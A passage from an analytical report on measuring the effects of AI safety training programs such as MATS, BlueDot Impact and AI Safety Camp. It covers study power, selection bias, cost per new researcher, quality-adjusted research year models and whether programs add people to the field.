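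Privacy is also a problem, because applicants gave their details for an admission decision, not for a study of their careers. Thomas-Walters suggests asking past applicants for consent or documenting another legal basis for using their data, removing names before the analysis, and adding a consent box to future application forms. Asking for consent now would bring back the problem of non-response, because rejected applicants with disappointing careers may be the least willing to agree.

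Programs might also publish such a study only if they liked the result. To prevent this, they could publish their definitions and planned analysis beforehand. They could also have someone who does not know which applicants got in decide who counts as working in AI safety. The search need not be expensive, since MATS already tracks its alumni's publications, with 584 entries across several cohorts, and could do the same for people on its waiting lists.

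### How many people a study would need

A single cohort is too small to detect anything but a large effect. In summer 2026 MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list. Suppose that researchers simply compare the shares of the two groups who later work in AI safety, and that about half of all these people do. They use the usual 5% significance level, which means that if the program had no effect, they would wrongly find one 5% of the time. They also want 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there. The smallest gap they could reliably detect is then:

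2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/120 + 1/63)) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points

If half the people on the waiting list entered the field, about 72% of those offered a place would have to enter it for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A true effect of 10 percentage points would mean 12 more people in AI safety from 120 offers. Many funders would gladly pay for that, but the study would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Failing to detect an effect would therefore not show that MATS had none. If the researchers observed a 10-point gap, their 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to 25 points, so they should publish the interval and not just whether the result was statistically significant.

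Five cohorts of this size, with 600 offers and 315 people on waiting lists, would lower the smallest detectable gap to about 10 points. Regression discontinuity would need more people than this simple comparison because it has to estimate how outcomes change with applicants' scores as well as the gap at the cutoff. For smaller programs such as LASR Labs, Thomas-Walters recommends pooling data across programs, although this would reveal little about any one of them. A limited lottery would also be too small to detect modest effects. If 30 mentors each chose at random between two equally good applicants, the study could detect only gaps of about 36 points or more.

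BlueDot Impact is better placed to compare applicants who were offered a place with those who were not. Its 2022 course alone had 342 offers and 108 other applicants, enough to detect a gap of about 15 percentage points between the two groups, and its later courses have been much larger.

### The few who matter most

ML4Good's reviewer made a more basic objection, that programs exist mainly for their best participants. The reviewer thought that in a cohort of 15, the top three often have more impact than the other 12 combined. MATS has likewise found it plausible that one to five fellows accounted for most of the impact of its summer 2023 program. A comparison near the cutoff would measure the effect on people who barely got in, so it could help a program decide whether to admit 60 or 70 people, but not whether to run at all.

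Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make the least difference to them. That is plausible, but even a small difference can matter a lot. If a top fellow's research is worth ten times as much as a marginal fellow's, starting it three months sooner is worth as much as two and a half extra years of the marginal fellow's work. The program may also give some top participants far more than a head start. For instance, researchers could examine the claim that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS by asking co-founders and early funders when the plans began and who else might have carried them out.

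It is also unclear how many of the people who later do best stand out when they apply. The reviewer could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted who ended up in the top tenth, but the two best people on Chan's published list had seemed ordinary at first. If some future founders are near the cutoff, a comparison of applicants there would include a few of them. But a study of 183 people might include only one or two, and the result could depend on whether they were above or below the cutoff.

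## Can the reports tell a funder whether to pay for training or for research?

Suppose a program compared applicants near its cutoff and found that it had brought 20 more people into AI safety. A donor would still not know whether the same money would have done more good if it had gone directly to existing researchers or projects. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal argues strongly for training but admits to having no rigorous way to compare it with direct work. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving funds MATS, BlueDot Impact and similar programs, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to the essay.

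The comparison needs at least six pieces of information, and the programs have published few of them:

| What a funder needs to know | What the programs have published |
|---|---|
| Full cost | ML4Good gives a fully loaded cost; BlueDot Impact gives £440 per student for one course, which may omit salaries |
| Careers that would not have happened otherwise | Participants' guesses and staff judgements, with no comparison group |
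| Quality of the later research | Counts of papers and citations |
| Years that people stay in the field | Mostly where alumni were on a single date |
| Who pays their later salaries | Some employers' names |
| Whether someone else would have filled the job | Nothing |

### What AI Safety Camp pays for a new researcher

Holton and Yagudin's 2024 assessment, which AI Safety Camp commissioned from the research firm Arb, comes closest to making the whole comparison. Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp, and they and the organisers could comment on a draft. Arb disclosed all this and said that Holton had investigated independently. But Leech was also one of the survey respondents who credited the camp with their move into AI safety.

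Arb looked up the publications of 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. Twenty-one of them (21%) had published nothing on AI before the camp and published something afterwards, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Arb excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, and judged that the camp had plausibly redirected the careers of the other 8 (8% of the 101). The 95% confidence interval for that 8% is about 4% to 15%, even if Arb judged every case correctly.

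Arb also surveyed participants, and 24 of 249 replied. Four said the camp was pivotal in their starting alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If it was pivotal for none of the 225 who didn't reply, the rate is 1.6%. Arb preferred the evidence from publications and settled on 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

The organisers had proposed annual budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 for about 100 participants. Combining each end of that range with the lower and higher rates gives four costs per new researcher, from $6,000 to $60,000. Arb used the middle two, $12,000 and $30,000, as its main range. At a rate of 1.6%, the cost would be $37,000 to $187,000. That rate is deliberately harsh, but it shows how much the result depends on a few people.

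For comparison, Arb used grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, to estimate that a year of an AI safety researcher's work cost about $80,000. A year's grant for someone still learning the skills cost about $53,000. The camp looks cheap next to either figure, but Arb counted someone as a new researcher after a single publication, which could be about AI in general, and did not try to judge its quality. BlueDot Impact's figure of £7,520 for each additional career is not directly comparable either, because it counts people in full-time safety work rather than people who publish.

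### Who pays the researcher afterwards

The usual argument for training is that its benefits last. Bergal compares spending a little time on direct work with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of their career. The second option looks far better as long as the friend is as talented and would not have entered the field anyway, though a funder also has to consider who would pay the friend.

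Arb presented the choice as $40,000 to create a new researcher or $80,000 to support an existing one for a year. If a university, government or company pays the newcomer's later salary, half a year of equally good research from the newcomer matches what the $40,000 would have bought from the existing researcher. If the newcomer's work is only a quarter as valuable, it takes two years. The employer still pays for that research, however, and if it would otherwise have hired a different safety researcher, the field has gained much less.

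If the same funder pays the salary, training is an extra cost. Five years of the newcomer's work cost $40,000 for training and $400,000 in salary, or $88,000 a year. The newcomer's work must be about 10% more valuable than the weakest existing project the funder would otherwise have supported at $80,000 a year. If the newcomer leaves after two years, the cost is $100,000 a year and the work must be 25% more valuable. If they stay for ten, it must be only 5% more valuable. Figures on how long alumni stay in the field would therefore be more useful here than more counts of first jobs.

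The quality of the marginal project is harder to know. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (since renamed), wrote that the funder had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. He added that it had too few grantmakers, so some good projects may have gone unfunded. When good projects are scarce, a new researcher does not have to be outstanding to improve on the marginal project. But Bergal thinks that opportunities in technical safety grantmaking have improved significantly since 2021, which would raise the standard a newcomer has to meet.

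Arb concluded tentatively that creating researchers was slightly better than funding a typical project. Some people with experience in the field seem to agree. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers who had worked on alignment how much money for a good grantmaker would be worth as much as one extra researcher from a program like MATS. The 50 usable answers varied widely, with a median of $125,000. The blogger rounded this to $100,000, and a commenter from MATS said that was four to five times the cost of adding one fellow, which implies a cost of $20,000 to $25,000.

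The survey behind this apparent bargain asked about a typical graduate. Another commenter objected that the next person admitted would usually be weaker, and that someone had already paid for the courses and groups that most fellows attend before MATS. The MATS commenter replied that mentors choose by different criteria, so fellows do not form a single ranking, and that an extra place sometimes allows another mentor to take part. This is a good reason to doubt that the next fellow would be much weaker, but it doesn't address the earlier costs.

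### Measuring both in research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that also runs training programs, published a way to measure training and research in the same unit. A quality-adjusted research year (QARY) is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist works at peak productivity, in the present, on adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. The Center gives other people and topics more or less weight. It counts a professor as ten scientists, for example, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. For each participant it calculates:

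QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral adds up the participant's research over 60 years. The Center calculates it with and without the program, takes the difference for all participants, and divides that difference by the program's cost in millions of dollars.

In its simplest example, a program spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. The program would lead them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The ten add 11.6, or 58 per $1 million.

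In that example, research in 2080 counts as much as research today. In its full models, the Center values research 20% less for each year of delay. With this discount, each 58-year career in the example counts as 2.9 years, and the result falls from 58 to about 3 per $1 million.

The full models, which include Center for AI Safety estimates for researchers funded directly, gave these results:

| Use of the money | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
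|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| ML safety course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Research scientist funded for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| PhD student funded for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Funding the scientist seems to be a slightly better use of money than the student group and nine times better than the course. This ranking depends on the Center's assumption that the scientist and the PhD student had ten times the average ability, while most students in the training programs were close to average. Without that assumption, the scientist's result falls from 170 to about 17, slightly below the course and about an eighth of the student group's, and the PhD student's falls to 3.5.

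The assumption has some merit, since a funder can look at an experienced scientist's past work before paying for more of it. But MATS also selects people with research records, and a fair comparison would credit its fellows for that. The scientist's cost matters just as much. At Arb's $80,000 a year instead of $500,000, a scientist of average ability would produce about 105 QARYs per $1 million, again close to the student group.

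The Center also assumed that the money moved the scientist from irrelevant research to work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model. It considered this work ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. But much direct research funding supports people who already work on safety. A grant adds nothing if another funder would have paid for the same work, just as a training program adds nothing if its participant would have got the same job at the same time.

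Assuming even a small change in what people study can also produce a very high estimate. The Center estimated that a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference would produce 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per $1 million. The estimate was high because the event cost little, many of the guests were professors, and the Center assumed that meeting people there would slightly change their research. It did not expect such events to remain that effective with larger budgets.

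The Center called its models "a starting point for discussion, not a final verdict". Many inputs were quick guesses by its staff or by people who run such programs, and reasonable disagreement about which topics matter could change a result a thousandfold. The models are still useful for finding which guess two people disagree about.

The 20% discount is one such guess. The Center argues that early researchers have more influence because new research topics often grow exponentially, and it considers even 30% plausible. At 20%, one year of research now is worth about six years of research eight years from now. Others think the most useful safety research will require more advanced AI systems. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, one year now would be worth only 0.23 years eight years from now, and training students would look much better.

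A positive discount also makes training harder to justify in Arb's example, because the funder pays immediately and gets the benefit later. At 20%, the newcomer's work would have to be about 15% better than the marginal project over five years, rather than 10%. But the delay may be short. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal wrote that people, including some university students, often begin useful work less than a year after getting involved. At the same discount, a seven-month delay, the middle of Kairos's estimate for its most promising participants, would reduce the value of their research by about 12%, and a two-year delay would reduce it by 36%.

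The Center did not model MATS or BlueDot Impact. Its results for student groups and undergraduate courses are a poor substitute, especially for MATS, whose fellows already do research during the program. Part of a donation to MATS in effect funds research directly, so an estimate for MATS would have to include that research as well as the fellows' later careers.

### Whether someone else would have filled the job

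Neither Arb's comparison nor the QARY models show what happens to the other candidates for a job. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have got there without the program and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. None of the 17 programs in her audit had published anything on the second condition.

Suppose an organisation hires Ines, the physicist, but could have hired someone 90% as productive in the same month. The organisation gains a tenth of Ines's output. The field also gains only that tenth if the other applicant leaves the field, but it gains more if they find other safety work. If the post would have stayed empty for six months, Ines adds half a year of research, not counting any difference in quality. Founders are an exception because they create jobs, which is one reason the organisations started by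 MATS alumni matter more than you would expect from their number.

The value of training depends on what the field is short of, and people who follow hiring closely disagree about what that is. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the available evidence in spring 2026, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships that year, though fewer would be new, since some people do more than one. She concluded that the programs were producing many junior researchers but that the field lacked senior researchers to guide them, as well as experienced managers and grantmakers. Żurek had been in the field for four months, and she noted that much of her evidence came from MATS and Coefficient Giving.

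Employers gave a similar account when MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations with money to hire still look for people who need little supervision. Some interviewees also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, because experienced engineers are better at spotting AI's mistakes. MATS chose the interviewees and summarised its impressions rather than counting answers. But its finding that places for junior researchers are scarce is more credible because it is awkward for an organisation that trains them.

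Job advertisements suggest that entry-level jobs are scarce too. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. About four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers.

The count in *AIS Hiring Snapshot* leaves out frontier labs and jobs that organisations fill through personal contacts, so it can't show how many fellows will find work.

Kairos argued in April 2026 that the biggest shortage is of generalists, people who can run programs, manage staff or start organisations. It said that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants but at most five who meet the main requirements. Kairos was launching a residency for generalists at the time, so it had an interest in this conclusion. MATS has since added a track for founders and field-builders.

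These views are compatible but have different consequences for a funder. If the field has too few supervisors, training more juniors will achieve little until more people can supervise them. Research grants will also achieve little if the best senior researchers already have all the money they can use. If the field has too few jobs, research grants that create jobs would make earlier spending on training more valuable. If it has too few generalists, a program that trains them could place fewer people than MATS does and still be worth more per placement.

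Programs can also help employers without adding anyone to the field. MATS's interviewees relied heavily on recommendations from people who had worked with a candidate, and a fellowship gives a mentor months to observe one. Thomas-Walters accepted that this screening was a service even if every fellow would have found a job anyway. If so, the selection that inflates a program's placement rate is partly a benefit, because it spares employers some screening they would otherwise have to do.

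If most of a fellowship's value comes from screening candidates, it may be an expensive way to screen them. Some employers suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Others found even three months too short to tell whether someone could work independently.

### What funders know and have not published

Coefficient Giving may already have better answers in its unpublished reviews of MATS, and Kidd expected it had examined its other large grantees in similar detail. He argued that these reviews might be better than an outside evaluation because Coefficient Giving employs many of the people who understand AI safety research well enough to judge it. He later said he would prefer a capable independent evaluator and would fund one himself if that were not a conflict of interest.

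Other commenters wanted the reviews released. One pointed out that choosing the best available grant differs from measuring a program's effects. Another asked Coefficient Giving to publish at least its analyses of grants above $10 million. Publication would let other donors check the assumptions and help applicants choose between programs. It might make grantmakers less frank, but they could remove confidential details and still publish the costs, definitions and main estimates.

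Bergal's published evidence is less specific. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% named at least one program or organisation that her team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. Respondents named university groups most often (82 people, or 25%). Only six named MATS, and five named the online AI Safety Fundamentals course. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when both were new, so it is weak evidence for or against them. Bergal also warns that her team found some respondents through the organisations it was funding.

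A different team at the funder has been more open about how it judges career programs. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes awards of $13.1 million to 28 organisations, chosen from 474 applications. Most of the funded work has little to do with AI safety, and global health is the largest single focus. The most common type of grant went to career advice and fellowship programs linked to effective altruism. For these, the team estimated how many people would move into high-impact work for a given cost and compared the result with a minimum standard.

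The team expects each dollar to produce about $5,500 of social benefit, based on estimates covering about 85% of the recommended grants. It calls these numbers early and uncertain, and does not say what the minimum standard was or how many career changes it expects. It also found that applicants varied widely in how they tracked their results, and is considering a project to set clearer standards.
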